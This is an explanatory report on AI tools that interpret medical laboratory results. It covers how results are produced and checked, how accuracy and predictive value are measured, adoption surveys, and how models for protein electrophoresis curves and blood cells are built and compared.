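# AI systems that interpret laboratory results: why laboratories adopt them and what safeguards they need

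## How a laboratory result is produced and read, and where AI comes in

Medical laboratories examine blood, urine and other samples and report the findings to the patient's clinicians. Instruments and software have long done most of the measuring. More recently, software has also begun to do some of the reading, such as sorting photographed blood cells into types, marking a protein curve as abnormal, or drafting an explanation of a finished report. An AI reader is any AI system that turns laboratory data into a reading, a classification, an alert or a comment. Laboratories turn to these tools mainly where people read slowly or disagree. *Lights and shadows of artificial intelligence in laboratory medicine* (Lippi and Plebani, 2025) lists automated checking of results and digital analysis of blood cells among the tools already in wide use.

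It is easier to see where an AI reader fits after following a sample through a laboratory that has none.

### One sample, from order to report

Laboratory professionals call the whole path the total testing process. The pathologist George Lundberg described the "life cycle" of a laboratory test in 1981, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention gave the idea its present name in 1986 (Lubin, Astles and colleagues, 2021, *Bringing the clinical laboratory into the strategy to advance diagnostic excellence*). The process has a preanalytical phase (before measurement), an analytical phase (measurement) and a postanalytical phase (after measurement).

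Suppose a doctor sees a tired 68-year-old man with back pain and orders potassium, calcium, creatinine (a waste product that the kidneys clear), a blood count, and a serum protein electrophoresis, which separates the proteins in his blood. The order goes into the laboratory information system, the software that stores the laboratory's orders and results and sends reports to the patient's record. A nurse draws blood into several barcoded tubes. The tube for the blood count contains potassium EDTA, which stops clotting by binding calcium. The tube for the chemistry tests must not contain this additive. The tubes travel to the laboratory, where staff register them, spin the chemistry tube to separate the serum, and check for samples that have clotted or turned pink from burst red cells. According to *Preanalytical Phase Errors*, these steps before measurement are the major source of error in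 laboratory diagnostics.

An analyser then measures the serum. Staff also run control materials with known values to check that the analyser is working. The US federal regulations in eCFR's *Analytic Systems* require a laboratory to run at least two controls of different concentrations on each day that it performs a test with a numerical result. The next step is a technical check of whether the controls passed, whether the analyser raised a warning (for example, about a clot or an expired reagent), and whether the result lies within the range that the instrument can measure.

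A technically sound result can still make no sense for the patient, so interpretation is a separate task. *Post-analytical laboratory work* (Lenicek Krleza, Honovic and colleagues, 2019), which sets out Croatian national recommendations, calls for two independent activities before a result is released. First, someone reviews the result by comparing it with the expected range, the diagnosis and the patient's earlier results. A qualified specialist then confirms it. The reviewer may repeat the test, phone the doctor or ask for a new sample. Some follow-up tests start automatically. For instance, an abnormal thyroid-stimulating hormone result can trigger a measurement of the thyroid hormone thyroxine. If one result remains in doubt, the laboratory leaves it out of the report and adds a comment explaining why. Otherwise, the laboratory information system sends the full report to the patient's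 record. Staff tell the clinician at once about any value that needs urgent treatment.

### Numbers, curves, spectra, images and combinations

The man's potassium is a number, and reading it means comparing it with limits and with earlier numbers. His electrophoresis is a curve, and the person reading it has to judge its shape because no single value is enough. An electric field separates the proteins in the serum, and an instrument traces how much protein lies at each position. A healthy sample gives one tall peak and a few low, broad humps. A narrow spike among the humps suggests that a single family of plasma cells is making large amounts of one antibody, which can be a sign of myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. A small spike on the shoulder of a normal peak is easy to miss.

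If a patient passes a kidney stone, the laboratory might record its infrared spectrum, which shows how strongly the ground-up stone absorbs each wavelength of infrared light. An analyst compares the pattern of peaks with those of known substances, and a stone made of two substances produces two overlapping patterns. If a patient's blood count looks odd, a technician will spread a drop of blood on a slide. The result is then an image, in which someone has to recognise cells by their size, colour and internal structure.

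Some findings also appear only when several results are read together. When a nurse draws blood from an arm with a drip running into it, the fluid dilutes some substances and adds others. Each value may look unremarkable on its own, even though the combination would be very unlikely in undiluted blood. In *How laboratory medicine will change in the near future*, Giesriegl, Mrazek and Cadamuro regard images as the first target for AI in the measurement phase, and expect it also to help turn spectra and density curves into discrete results.

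### Reference intervals, delta checks and autoverification

Laboratories had ways of reading numbers consistently well before they had AI, and any new tool has to work alongside them.

The oldest aid to reading a result is the reference interval, the range printed next to the result. It usually covers the middle 95% of results from a defined group of healthy people, from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile, so about one healthy person in twenty falls outside it on any given test. *The Role and Limitations of the Reference Interval Within Clinical Chemistry* (Timbrell, 2024) extends this to panels of tests. If the tests were independent, the chance that all of a healthy person's results fall inside their intervals would be 0.95 raised to the number of tests, or about 60% for ten tests and 36% for twenty. Real tests are partly related, so these figures are not exact, but a long panel will often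 flag something in a person with nothing wrong. This is one reason to avoid the older name "normal range", which suggests that everyone outside the range is ill.

A reference interval compares the patient with other people. The delta check compares him with himself: it is the difference between the current result and his previous result on the same test, set against a limit. A difference beyond the limit may mean that his condition has changed, or that something is wrong with the sample, such as another patient's blood in the tube. One common way to set the limit is the reference change value:

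RCV (%) = √2 × Z × √(CV_A² + CV_I²)

CV_A is the random variation of the measurement and CV_I is the natural variation within one person, both as percentages. The formula includes √2 because both results are subject to both kinds of variation, and Z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Creatinine varies within a person by about 4.4%, so with a measurement variation of 3%, the limit is about 15%. If the man's creatinine was 80 µmol/L last month and is 100 now, it has risen by 25%, so the software will hold the result even if both values lie within the reference interval.

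Delta checks work much better for some tests than for others. The average size of red cells hardly changes within one person but differs a good deal between people, so a swapped tube tends to show up. Potassium varies almost as much within a person as between people, so a result from someone else's blood may look plausible. *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* (Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues, 2025) therefore advises delta checks only for frequently ordered tests whose variation within a person is small relative to the variation between people. The purpose of the check has also shifted since the 1970s. According to *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks*, barcodes and better instruments have made it a weak way to detect mix-ups, and it now seems more useful for noticing real change in the patient.

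Rule-based autoverification combines such checks. Software tests each result against a list of written rules. If the result passes all of them, no person needs to look at it, but a single failure sends it to a specialist. The rules can sit in the instrument, in the laboratory information system, or in middleware, a program that passes data between the two. *Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination* describes a system at Zhongshan Hospital that had 359 rules for 60 tests. Most concerned the instrument's measuring range and its alarms. Each test also had one limit on the value and one delta check, and a handful of rules covered critical values and the logical relationships between tests. A logic rule can be as simple as checking that direct bilirubin does not exceed total bilirubin, of which it is a part.

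With auto-release, a result that passes the autoverification rules goes straight to the patient's record. A laboratory can also run the rules but still have a person release the result.

### Five functions of AI tools

In *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad (2026) sort laboratory AI tools by what they do. Pattern recognition tools identify something in the data, such as a spike in the man's protein curve. Error detection tools look for signs that the process has failed. For example, one compares a blood count with the patient's earlier ones and raises an alert if the blood probably came from someone else. Prediction tools estimate something not yet known, such as the likelihood of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) from routine results. Decision support tools recommend an action, such as releasing a report or holding it for review.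 Text generation tools write text, such as a plain-language explanation of a report for the patient.

One product may do several of these things, and the function alone is a poor guide to the risk. A generated comment sent directly to a patient at night carries much more risk than the same comment corrected by a specialist before release. The intended use therefore matters more than the category. It is the written statement of what a tool is for, which samples and patients it covers, and who acts on its output.

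### Fixed rules, learned models and language models

The same mistake can show how the underlying techniques differ. Suppose some potassium EDTA, the additive in the man's blood count tube, got into his chemistry tube. It adds potassium and binds calcium and magnesium, so his report falsely shows a dangerously high potassium.

A fixed rule for this exists. In a Turkish university hospital that Çinpolat (2026), in *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time*, describes, the software holds the results if potassium is above 7 mmol/L and at least one other value is low: calcium below 8 mg/dL, magnesium below 1.2 mg/dL, or the enzyme alkaline phosphatase below 50 U/L. Anyone on the staff can read this rule, predict what it will do and argue about the numbers. It gives the same answer every time. It also has hard edges, since a contaminated sample with a potassium of 6.9 gets past it however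 low the calcium is. (Another rule may still stop that sample.)

To make a learned model, developers collect past samples, each labelled as contaminated or not, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output matches the labels as closely as possible. *Generative AI and medical oncologists* describes the same procedure for images that an expert has marked as showing a tumour or not. The finished model takes in all the man's values at once and typically returns a probability, and someone chooses the threshold above which the laboratory acts. Such a model can flag the sample with a potassium of 6.9 because it weighs the values together. It has no line of text that staff can read and dispute, so they find out how it behaves by testing it. Its quality depends on the labels and on how closely the old samples resemble the new ones. For images, developers mostly use deep learning,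 which uses networks with many layers of these internal numbers. Some learned models need no labels and flag unusual combinations of values.

A language model is another kind of learned model. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Large Language Models in Medicine* describes it as a text-processing network that developers train on large volumes of text to predict the next word. Some versions also read images. Given the man's results and a question, it could write that the high potassium and low calcium suggest contamination with EDTA and that the laboratory should ask for a new sample. Its attraction is that no one had to program that case. But its output is free text, whereas the other model gave a probability, and Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad point out that this output can change with the wording of the request, the settings and the version of the model. Any explanation the model adds is also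 generated text, and nobody should treat it as a record of how the model produced the answer.

Ordinary autoverification uses fixed rules and is not AI as this report uses the term. Developers have also built autoverification systems from learned models, and these are AI readers.

### Measuring whether a tool works

People test an AI reader by counting how often it agrees with a reference standard, which is the answer they treat as correct, such as an expert reading or the result of a more definitive test. The invented counts below are for a tool that flags spikes in 1,000 protein curves, with a panel of experts as the reference standard.

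| | Experts see a spike | Experts see no spike | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the curve | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Tool does not flag it | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool detects, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, here 855 of 900, or 95%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. Of the 135 flagged curves, 90 (67%) have a spike, so a third of the alerts are false alarms despite the higher sensitivity and specificity.

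*Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) explains how these measures change. Lowering the threshold for an alert raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, so the choice of threshold depends on whether a missed case or a false alarm does more harm. Sensitivity and specificity stay roughly stable when the same tool is used on another group of patients, but positive predictive value falls as the condition becomes rarer. All of these figures depend on the accuracy of the reference standard. If the experts overlooked a faint spike that the tool found, it counts as the tool's error.

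The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) distinguishes verification from validation in the international vocabulary of measurement it maintains. JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.44 verification* defines verification as providing objective evidence that an item fulfils specified requirements. For validation, JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.45 validation* adds the condition that those requirements are adequate for an intended use. For an AI reader, verification means checking, in the laboratory that will use it, that the tool performs as its maker states. Validation means showing with evidence that the tool works well enough for its intended use.

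Establishing a reference interval takes more work than verifying one. Timbrell gives 120 healthy people as the recommended minimum for establishing an interval. *Verification of quantitative analytical methods in medical laboratories* describes a check with 20 to verify an interval that a manufacturer has already established. US regulations make a similar distinction for laboratory tests. According to eCFR, a laboratory that introduces an unmodified test cleared or approved by the Food and Drug Administration must show that it can match the manufacturer's figures for accuracy, precision and measuring range, and that the manufacturer's reference intervals suit its own patients. A laboratory that has modified a test or developed one in-house must establish the test's performance itself, and must cover more characteristics.

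Autoverification, which Rimac and colleagues call "autovalidation", checks one patient's result. It can be confused with verification and validation in the sense above, which concern the tool. A laboratory may have verified that the curve-reading tool reaches 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity on its own instrument. But if the maker validated the tool only for suggesting readings to a specialist, that evidence does not cover releasing unflagged curves that no one has looked at. If the laboratory released them anyway, the ten missed spikes in the table would go out as normal reports.

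## Deciding whether a result needs an AI reader

A laboratory that already has analysers, written rules and trained staff needs a reason to add an AI reader. Laboratories and vendors usually give one of five reasons: people disagree about the reading, most samples are normal and dull to read, there are too few staff for the work, manual work causes mistakes, or the finding depends on many values at once. Each reason is true in some settings, but the laboratory has to check whether it is true of the test in question. Sometimes a cheaper fix removes the problem.

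### Human reading is fallible

*Artificial intelligence in experimental and clinical in vitro analysis* notes that cell counts and judgements of cell shape vary with the reader's experience and fatigue. A wrong analysis of a kidney stone can lead to the wrong treatment, because doctors choose how to prevent the next stone partly by the composition of the last one.

Siener, Buchholz and colleagues (2016), in *Quality Assessment of Urinary Stone Analysis*, compared nine laboratories in eight European countries. Between 2010 and 2014, each laboratory analysed the same 24 samples without knowing what they contained. The samples were pure substances or mixtures of two or three. A laboratory earned points for each substance it found, lost a point for each false finding, and needed 75% of the maximum to pass. Five of the nine passed: four of the seven that used infrared spectra and the only one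 that used X-ray diffraction, which identifies crystals by how they scatter X-rays. The one laboratory that still used chemical analysis failed. Some of the errors could have badly misled a doctor. For example, one infrared laboratory reported pure cholesterol as cystine, which forms stones in people with an inherited disorder.

These errors do not by themselves make a case for AI, because the survey tested whole laboratories, including their instruments and reference spectra, and not just the people reading the results. The errors were also unevenly spread. The infrared laboratories failed to identify calcium oxalate monohydrate, one of the most common components, in 23 of 70 attempts. Two laboratories accounted for 18 of those failures, and one of the two usually wrote only "calcium oxalate" without naming the form. The other five laboratories failed five times between them. This looks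 more like a problem with equipment, reference spectra or training at two laboratories, the three causes that Siener and colleagues blame, than a task that people cannot do.

They also warn that most programs for evaluating spectra automatically were unreliable on mixtures. Only about 7% of real stones consist of a single substance. They add that the quality of such software depends largely on its library of reference spectra. A laboratory with a poor library could therefore have bought software and continued to make the same errors. The warning is ten years old, and the Mayo Clinic in the United States has since put a machine-learning model for stone spectra into routine use. A laboratory should still find out which part of its process is failing before it replaces the reader.

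### Most samples are normal

In most laboratories, up to 95% of stool samples examined for parasites can be negative, according to Keen's 2024 article *Preparing for AI in clinical laboratories*. The article describes a tool from the company Techcyte that sorts what is on the slide into classes such as parasite cysts and blood cells, sends negative findings to the laboratory information system and flags the rest for a technologist. Techcyte claims that the tool has a sensitivity of 98.9%, is five times more sensitive than manual examination, and takes 30 seconds, compared with five minutes for a person.

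These numbers come from the vendor, and it isn't clear how the first two fit together. If "five times" meant that manual readers find a fifth as many infections, they would miss about four in five. It may refer to something else, such as the smallest number of parasites the method can detect in a sample.

The time saving is more plausible, but it depends on leaving the slides that the tool marks as negative unchecked. If 50 of 1,000 samples contain parasites, reading the 950 negatives at five minutes each takes about 79 hours. The laboratory saves most of that time only if nobody reads the slides marked negative, so any parasite missed on them would stay missed. At this infection rate, a tool with 98.9% sensitivity would miss about one infection in every 2,000 samples, and one with 90% sensitivity would miss ten. Overall accuracy doesn't help distinguish these tools, because a laboratory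 that reported every sample as negative without looking would be right 95% of the time.

The same arithmetic applies to a 2026 study from Ichilov hospital in Tel Aviv. The hospital's laboratory tests for lupus anticoagulant, a sign of antibodies that interfere with clotting and can cause thrombosis, strokes and miscarriages. No single test can confirm it or rule it out, so each work-up takes about seven clotting tests on average. Bentzi Katz, who runs the haematology laboratory, wrote in ynet that he and his colleagues reviewed 7,454 past work-ups and found that nearly 90% had ended negative. They then used a model to look for an early sign of a negative result, and found it in the ratio between two versions of a clotting test that the laboratory already ran. The two versions contain different amounts of phospholipid, a fatty substance that the antibodies target. When the model classed a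 sample as very likely negative, it was right about 98% of the time. All other samples, whether suspicious or unclear, would still get the full set of tests.

The design is cautious and the finding is encouraging, but the 98% should be compared with the 90% that the laboratory would get by calling everything negative. The 98% also doesn't show how many true cases the model would miss, because that depends on how many work-ups it classes as likely negative. If it classed 5,000 that way, 2% of them, or 100 patients, would be positive, which is about one in eight of the roughly 750 positives in total. If it classed only 1,000 that way, it would miss 20 cases but save far fewer tests. Katz does not say how many work-ups the model would have spared, so the benefit and harm can't be worked out yet.

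*Incidence of thromboembolic events in asymptomatic carriers* reports how well a simpler screen, using one type of antibody test, ruled out related antibodies in 5,245 patients. A negative screen was right 99.3% of the time, but about 91% of the patients had none of the antibodies. The screen missed 35 of the 461 patients who had at least one, or about 8%.

The share of negatives also differs between hospitals. In *Testing lupus anticoagulants in a real-life scenario*, only 1,484 of 2,312 work-ups (64%) were negative. If the Ichilov model kept the same sensitivity and specificity there, about 9% of its "likely negative" calls would be wrong instead of 2%. Katz says the next step is to test the approach in other laboratories and on other test systems. A laboratory with a different mix of patients would need to wait for those results or do the testing itself.

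### Staff are short and volumes are rising

Laboratories are short of staff, at least in the United States. The American Society for Clinical Pathology (ASCP) has surveyed laboratory vacancies for almost 40 years. Its *AI, Staffing Pressures, and a Shifting Workforce* (2025) cites official projections of more than 24,000 openings a year, compared with about 8,800 graduates of training programmes. The full survey results, in *The American Society for Clinical Pathology 2024 Vacancy Survey of medical laboratories* (2025), show that vacancy rates were lower than in 2022 but higher than before the pandemic, and that retirement rates were rising in 10 of 17 kinds of laboratory department. Workloads can also rise suddenly. FOX 35's *AI transforms medical lab results on the Space Coast* reports that the workload at Health First, a group of 17 laboratories in Florida that handles over nine million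 vials a year, rose by about 15% after a nearby hospital closed in 2025.

There is much less evidence that AI readers relieve the shortage. Part of what FOX 35 calls AI at Health First is robots that sort samples and cap vials, which is useful but doesn't involve reading results. Most laboratories in ASCP's survey had seen no change in staffing that they could attribute to AI. They may still have saved time without changing their headcount, but nobody seems to have measured the hours saved across many laboratories.

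A new tool takes up staff time before it saves any. Respondents to the ASCP survey named limited IT resources, long validation and training among the hurdles. In Keen's article, David McClintock, who leads computational pathology at the Mayo Clinic, says that connecting an AI tool to existing software takes considerable effort, that maintaining it requires new skills, and that a laboratory should ask whether the tool will ever pay for itself. An understaffed department will have trouble sparing an experienced technologist for months of testing.

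Managers should also be careful with productivity figures. Cyndee Jones, who directs laboratory services at Valley Health in Virginia, explains in *Data analytics in the medical laboratory* (2026), a survey article in the trade magazine MLO, that her staffing target comes from comparison with laboratories of similar size. As these laboratories all lose staff, they look more efficient on paper and the target changes. A tool that lets a laboratory run with fewer people would look good on this measure regardless of its effect on quality.

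### Typing errors and combinations of values

Many laboratory mistakes have little to do with judgement. *Artificial intelligence in experimental and clinical in vitro analysis* reports that 46–68% of errors occur before the measurement and 18.5–47% after it. An AI reader that interprets a curve cannot detect that the tube came from the wrong patient or stop someone from typing 14 instead of 41 afterwards.

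Staff still enter some results into the patient's record by hand. Jones describes tests with no connection to the record, whose results staff write on paper and scan in, so they are hard to find later and do not appear alongside the others. An instrument interface, which sends results straight from the analyser to the laboratory information system, removes the typing without any AI. In MLO's survey, 73% of respondents had their analysers connected this way. A laboratory that introduces an AI reader and an interface together can credit the AI with the benefits of both. Before the Mayo Clinic automated its stone analysis, a technician typed in each result and a second one reviewed the interpretation, so some of the time saved presumably came from ending the typing.

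The case for AI is stronger when a finding depends on a combination of many values. A person can compare four or five numbers with last week's, but can't do the same for fourteen numbers hundreds of times a day. Over 22 weeks, a machine-learning model checked 38,187 routine blood counts and found 12 tubes that contained the wrong patient's blood, including some that the laboratory's usual procedures had missed. Only about one in nine of its alerts was correct, but that may be acceptable when the error is dangerous and a check takes a few minutes.

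When an AI system combines test values, any problems with those values carry over into its interpretation. *EFLM checklist for the assessment of AI/ML studies in laboratory medicine*, by Carobene, Cadamuro and colleagues, gives the example of D-dimer, a marker of clotting that laboratories report in two kinds of unit, which differ by a factor of about two. A person who knows the local unit allows for this, but a model that learned from one unit and receives the other will interpret the same blood sample as having a different D-dimer level.

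### How many laboratories use AI, and what they have gained

The usual figure for AI adoption, about a quarter of laboratories, comes from *A comprehensive survey of artificial intelligence adoption in European laboratory medicine*, which went out through a European federation's mailing lists in October 2023. After incomplete responses and those from outside Europe were removed, 195 of 426 remained, and 25.6% of the laboratories reported ongoing AI projects. A project can range from a student's spreadsheet to a tool in daily use. Carobene and colleagues, who cite the same figure, add that routine use remains limited and that most published systems are research prototypes.

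Newer surveys include ASCP's, which first asked US laboratories about AI in 2024. *Artificial intelligence in clinical microbiology* (2025) covers members of the Italian association of clinical microbiologists, and *Awareness, attitudes, and perceived barriers to artificial intelligence adoption* (Palaoğlu, Oğuz and colleagues, 2026) covers staff in Turkish biochemistry laboratories. The MLO survey is the most recent.

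| Place and time | Who answered | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, October 2023 | 195 laboratory professionals | 25.6% had ongoing projects |
| United States, 2024 | Medical laboratories | 17.4% used AI |
| Italy, December 2024 to March 2025 | 163 microbiology professionals | 25.4% used AI |
| Turkey, May to June 2025 | 170 biochemistry staff | Minimal routine use |
| United States, published March 2026 | 127 laboratory professionals | 7% active use, 11% pilots, 61% no near-term plans |

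These numbers do not form a trend, because the surveys covered different kinds of laboratory and used different questions. People who are interested in AI may also be more likely to answer. Much of the use that ASCP found was in information systems, quality work and the examination of tissue, so 17.4% overstates how many laboratories have an AI reader for blood or urine results. Most laboratories probably still work without one, so a laboratory that decides to wait would not be unusual.

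Expectations for AI in laboratories far exceed its current use. In Turkey, 59.4% of respondents expected laboratories to move to AI-supported systems within five years. Siemens Healthineers' *Healthcare Executives Signal Growing Strategic Value of Laboratory Services* (2026) reports that 64% of 155 US healthcare executives were prioritising AI or decision-support tools for upgrades. The company sells laboratory equipment and paid for the survey, which records only what executives want to buy. By contrast, only 4% of laboratory professionals in the MLO survey named AI tools as a strategic IT priority, while 20% wanted to replace their laboratory information system.

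Measured benefits are scarcer. The Mayo Clinic counted 20,000 stones in the first 90 days of its system and could release 40% of them in bulk. That is a real change in the work, but it doesn't show how many of the released results were correct. The Ichilov figure comes from past samples. Techcyte's speed is a vendor's claim, and the Health First director who praised "accuracy, consistency" to FOX 35 gave no numbers. *Artificial intelligence in laboratory medicine* (2026), from the US professional body for laboratory medicine, calls for investment in research to establish a solid evidence base. A manager who needs a business case will have to measure the current error rate and reading time locally, because there is little else to compare a tool with.

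### What to compare first

The closest competitor to an AI reader is often a better written rule. Once the Ichilov group knew that the ratio of two clotting tests was informative, an obvious next step was to try a rule with a cut-off on that ratio, which staff could read and which might do nearly as well as the model. Many laboratories still have no rule for comparing such tests. In *Laboratory practice on detection of antiphospholipid antibodies*, a 2024 survey of British practice, 41 centres used two versions of this kind of clotting test on at least some samples, but only 12 used an algorithm to compare the results. In *Testing lupus anticoagulants in a real-life scenario*, the best single test gave a higher value for a random positive patient than for a random negative one about 84% of the time. That is too much overlap to rule patients out safely, but it is a baseline that a model should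 clearly beat.

A laboratory can also ask whether it should be doing the test at all. If nine in ten work-ups are negative, some of the orders were probably unnecessary. *Routine Lupus Anticoagulant Sensitive aPTT Testing Can Prevent Unnecessary LA Testing* (2023) notes that routine screening of general hospital patients for lupus anticoagulant is discouraged. The laboratory could discuss this with the departments that order the most tests, which takes little effort.

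Scanning barcodes on the tube and the patient's wristband at the bedside addresses the cause of mix-ups, whereas a model that compares blood counts finds some of them afterwards. A laboratory can use both, but one without bedside scanning should probably start with scanning. Transcription errors call for an interface, which can be hard to get. 54% of MLO's respondents named the link between the laboratory system and the patient record as an obstacle. An AI reader usually needs the same link, so money spent on it is seldom wasted.

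The stone survey suggests that training and better reference material would help, since four laboratories passed with the same method that three others failed with. A laboratory that buys an AI tool still needs training. Among the Turkish respondents, 57.6% had never had any training in AI, and only 2.5% of the Italian respondents had trained data scientists on staff.

A laboratory that sees a difficult type of sample only twice a month may do best to send it to a specialist laboratory, which sees enough of them to stay in practice and may have a better method. In the stone survey, the X-ray diffraction laboratory found every component of every sample, although it also reported two substances that were not there. Referral takes longer, however, and Jones observes that laboratories that send tests away can no longer train students in them, and that training programmes then close, which makes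 the staff shortage worse.

### Three questions before choosing a tool

A laboratory can find out what makes a result hard to read by giving two experienced people the same hundred past samples, without showing either the other's answers, and timing them. If they disagree about faint or mixed patterns, an AI reader may help, provided that someone can establish the right answers to test it against. If they agree and can explain how they decide, their explanation is already most of a written rule. If they agree but are bored and slow, a screening tool or fewer test orders would help. If the readings are correct but the reports are wrong, the errors come from typing or labelling.

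Laboratories need to weigh the harm from missed cases and false alarms separately. In the Ichilov design, a false alarm leads only to the full set of tests that every patient gets today, while a missed case may leave someone at risk of a stroke untreated. So the threshold should favour false alarms, even if the tool then saves less work. For stones, Siener and colleagues consider a wrong name worse for the patient than the answer "not identifiable". A tool that must always name a substance would be a poor choice there, however high its average accuracy.

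The decision depends partly on whether anyone would notice an error. Doctors often catch a falsely high potassium by repeating the test. If a stool sample is wrongly reported as negative, the doctor may suspect an error when the patient stays ill, but may just as easily trust the report and look for another cause. With lupus anticoagulant, when the model wrongly clears a sample, the laboratory skips the tests that would have revealed the mistake. The laboratory can recover some of that information by running the full set of tests on a random share of the cleared samples, and it should subtract the cost from the expected saving.

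It is reasonable to try an AI reader, even with little evidence that it works, if the results are hard to interpret and a mistake would do little harm and soon be noticed. If a mistake would do serious harm and go unnoticed, the tool can still flag samples for a second look, but a person should continue to read every sample. If using the tool this way saves nothing, the laboratory does not need it for that test.

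## Choosing a tool to read curves, spectra, images and combined results

Products that read curves and products that read cells both take in a signal and return a label, usually with a confidence score. They differ in their training data and in what happens when a sample doesn't fit the patterns they learned. A buyer can learn little about either difference from a headline accuracy figure.

### From signal to answer

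The 68-year-old man's protein curve is recorded as a list of numbers, one for each time the instrument measured the protein passing its detector. *Machine learning evaluation for identification of M-proteins in human serum* (Sopasakis, Nilsson and colleagues, 2024) used 300 such readings per curve. The infrared spectrum of a kidney stone is a similar list, with one absorption value for each wavelength. A photograph of a blood cell is a grid of numbers giving the brightness and colour of each pixel.

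Software then cleans the signal so that samples from different days can be compared. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of a deep learning-based protein electrophoresis classification algorithm*, trained a model on pictures of protein curves from a Korean hospital. They converted each picture to greyscale, resized it to 256 by 256 pixels and evened out the contrast. Cleaning can also do harm, because smoothing can remove a very small spike along with the noise it resembles. Biagioli, Lanzilao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Serum Protein Electrophoresis*, therefore want laboratories to validate the cleaning step too. They add that the manufacturer's own processing may already have altered the data an instrument exports, so "raw" curves from two brands may not be comparable.

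Next, the model extracts features, properties of the signal that help to tell one answer from another. A developer can choose features by hand, such as the share of protein under each hump, or a convolutional network can learn them. The network slides a short row of weights along the signal, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it and adds up the results. With the weights −1, 2, −1, a steady slope with the values 10, 11, 12 gives −10 + 22 − 12 = 0, while a narrow spike with the values 10, 15, 10 gives −10 + 30 − 10 = 10. These weights therefore detect spikes and give zero on steady slopes. Training sets them, along with a very large number of others, and later layers combine the simple responses into more complicated ones, such as a response to a spike on the shoulder of a hump.

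The last layer gives each possible answer, or class, a score *z*. A standard formula turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p(class k) = e^(z_k) ÷ (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_n))

Some AI tools give a probability for each class a result could belong to. *Evaluating AI in leukocyte classification* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI reader for blood cells against 15 experts. For one immature white cell, the system gave a probability of 0.62 to promyelocyte and 0.37 to myelocyte, the next stage of development. Six experts chose promyelocyte and nine chose myelocyte, the reference answer. A probability of 0.62 doesn't guarantee that the system is right in 62% of such cases, so someone has to check by counting how often it is right.

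The laboratory, or more often the manufacturer, then sets a confidence threshold. At a threshold of 0.90, the software sends the cell in the example to a person, while at 0.60 it files the cell as a promyelocyte, which the reference panel considered wrong. A higher threshold usually means fewer errors and more manual work. But a threshold only catches cases in which the probabilities are spread out, and a model can give a wrong answer a probability of 0.99.

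### Trees for tables, networks for images

A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions about a row of values, such as whether total protein is below 60 g/L and, if so, whether albumin is below 30 g/L. Tree-based models combine hundreds of trees. In a random forest, each tree is trained on a different random part of the data, and the model uses the trees' most common answer. In gradient boosting, each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Tree-based models suit a table such as a blood count, where every column has a fixed meaning, the units differ, and crossing a limit often matters more than the exact value. They also take little computing power to train. Sopasakis and colleagues trained all their models in under 20 minutes on an ordinary processor.

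A decision tree treats the columns as unrelated. It doesn't represent the fact that reading 241 comes after reading 240, so a spike that shifts by five readings becomes a different pattern. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position, so it can find the spike in either place. This is a large advantage for photographs, where a nucleus may lie anywhere in the frame.

Protein curves fall between the two. Albumin and the other main proteins appear at roughly the same positions on every curve, so tree models can do well on them. The best tree model that Sopasakis and colleagues tested reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.993. The AUC is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a random positive sample than to a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Elfert, Kaminski and colleagues also got good results with a random forest in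 *Expert-level detection of M-proteins in serum protein electrophoresis using machine learning*.

Mazuir (2026), in *Development and Validation of a Protein Electrophoresis Classification Algorithm*, compared the two approaches on the same samples. Mazuir converted each picture that Lee and colleagues had used for their network into a row of 150 numbers and gave the rows to a boosted tree model. The average sensitivity across six patterns rose from 77% with the network to 85% with the tree model. This gain is weaker evidence for tree models than it looks, because the tree model also received each patient's total protein and albumin, which the network did not, and Lee and colleagues had used total protein to define one of the six patterns (low protein).

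The trees did worse on spikes, the finding that matters most. They found about 20 of 29, and the network found 25. Mazuir suspects that the network learned to recognise marks that staff had drawn by hand at the edges of the spikes. Only the pictures with a spike had these marks, and Mazuir removed them before training the trees. If the suspicion is right, the network's score doesn't show how well it would read a laboratory's curves, which would all be unmarked.

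### Why a small M-protein is easy to miss

Electrophoresis sorts the serum proteins into albumin, which forms the tall peak, and the alpha-1, alpha-2, beta and gamma regions. Most antibodies end up in the gamma region. A healthy person has a vast number of plasma cell families, or clones, and each makes a slightly different antibody. The antibodies travel at slightly different speeds, so together they form a broad hump. When one clone outgrows the others, its identical antibodies travel together and produce the spike. Laboratories call this antibody an M-protein, or paraprotein. Other conditions change the curve differently. For example, a broad swelling of the gamma region means that many clones are active at once, as in a long infection.

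A large M-protein is easy to see, but a small one may be only a bump on an uneven hump. It is even harder to see in the beta region, where it can look like a normal peak that is a little too tall. M-proteins of the antibody type IgA often appear there. When the task was to identify the antibody type, Sopasakis and colleagues' best model labelled 111 of 185 IgA samples (60%) as healthy, compared with 101 of 1,020 samples (10%) for IgG, the most common type. A buyer could not tell from the AUC of 0.993 alone that the tool missed most IgA samples.

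Their data also provide almost no evidence about small M-proteins, because only 22 of the roughly 14,500 samples with a single M-protein of the three main types had less than 1 g/L. What counts as small varies between publications. Two of the spikes that Lee and colleagues' network missed measured 0.6 and 0.7 g/dL, which is 6 and 7 g/L. AIRSPE, a Chinese system trained on 166,003 curves, found M-proteins that people had missed, most of them below 0.5 g/L. Publications use different units, so these are worth checking before comparing two brochures.

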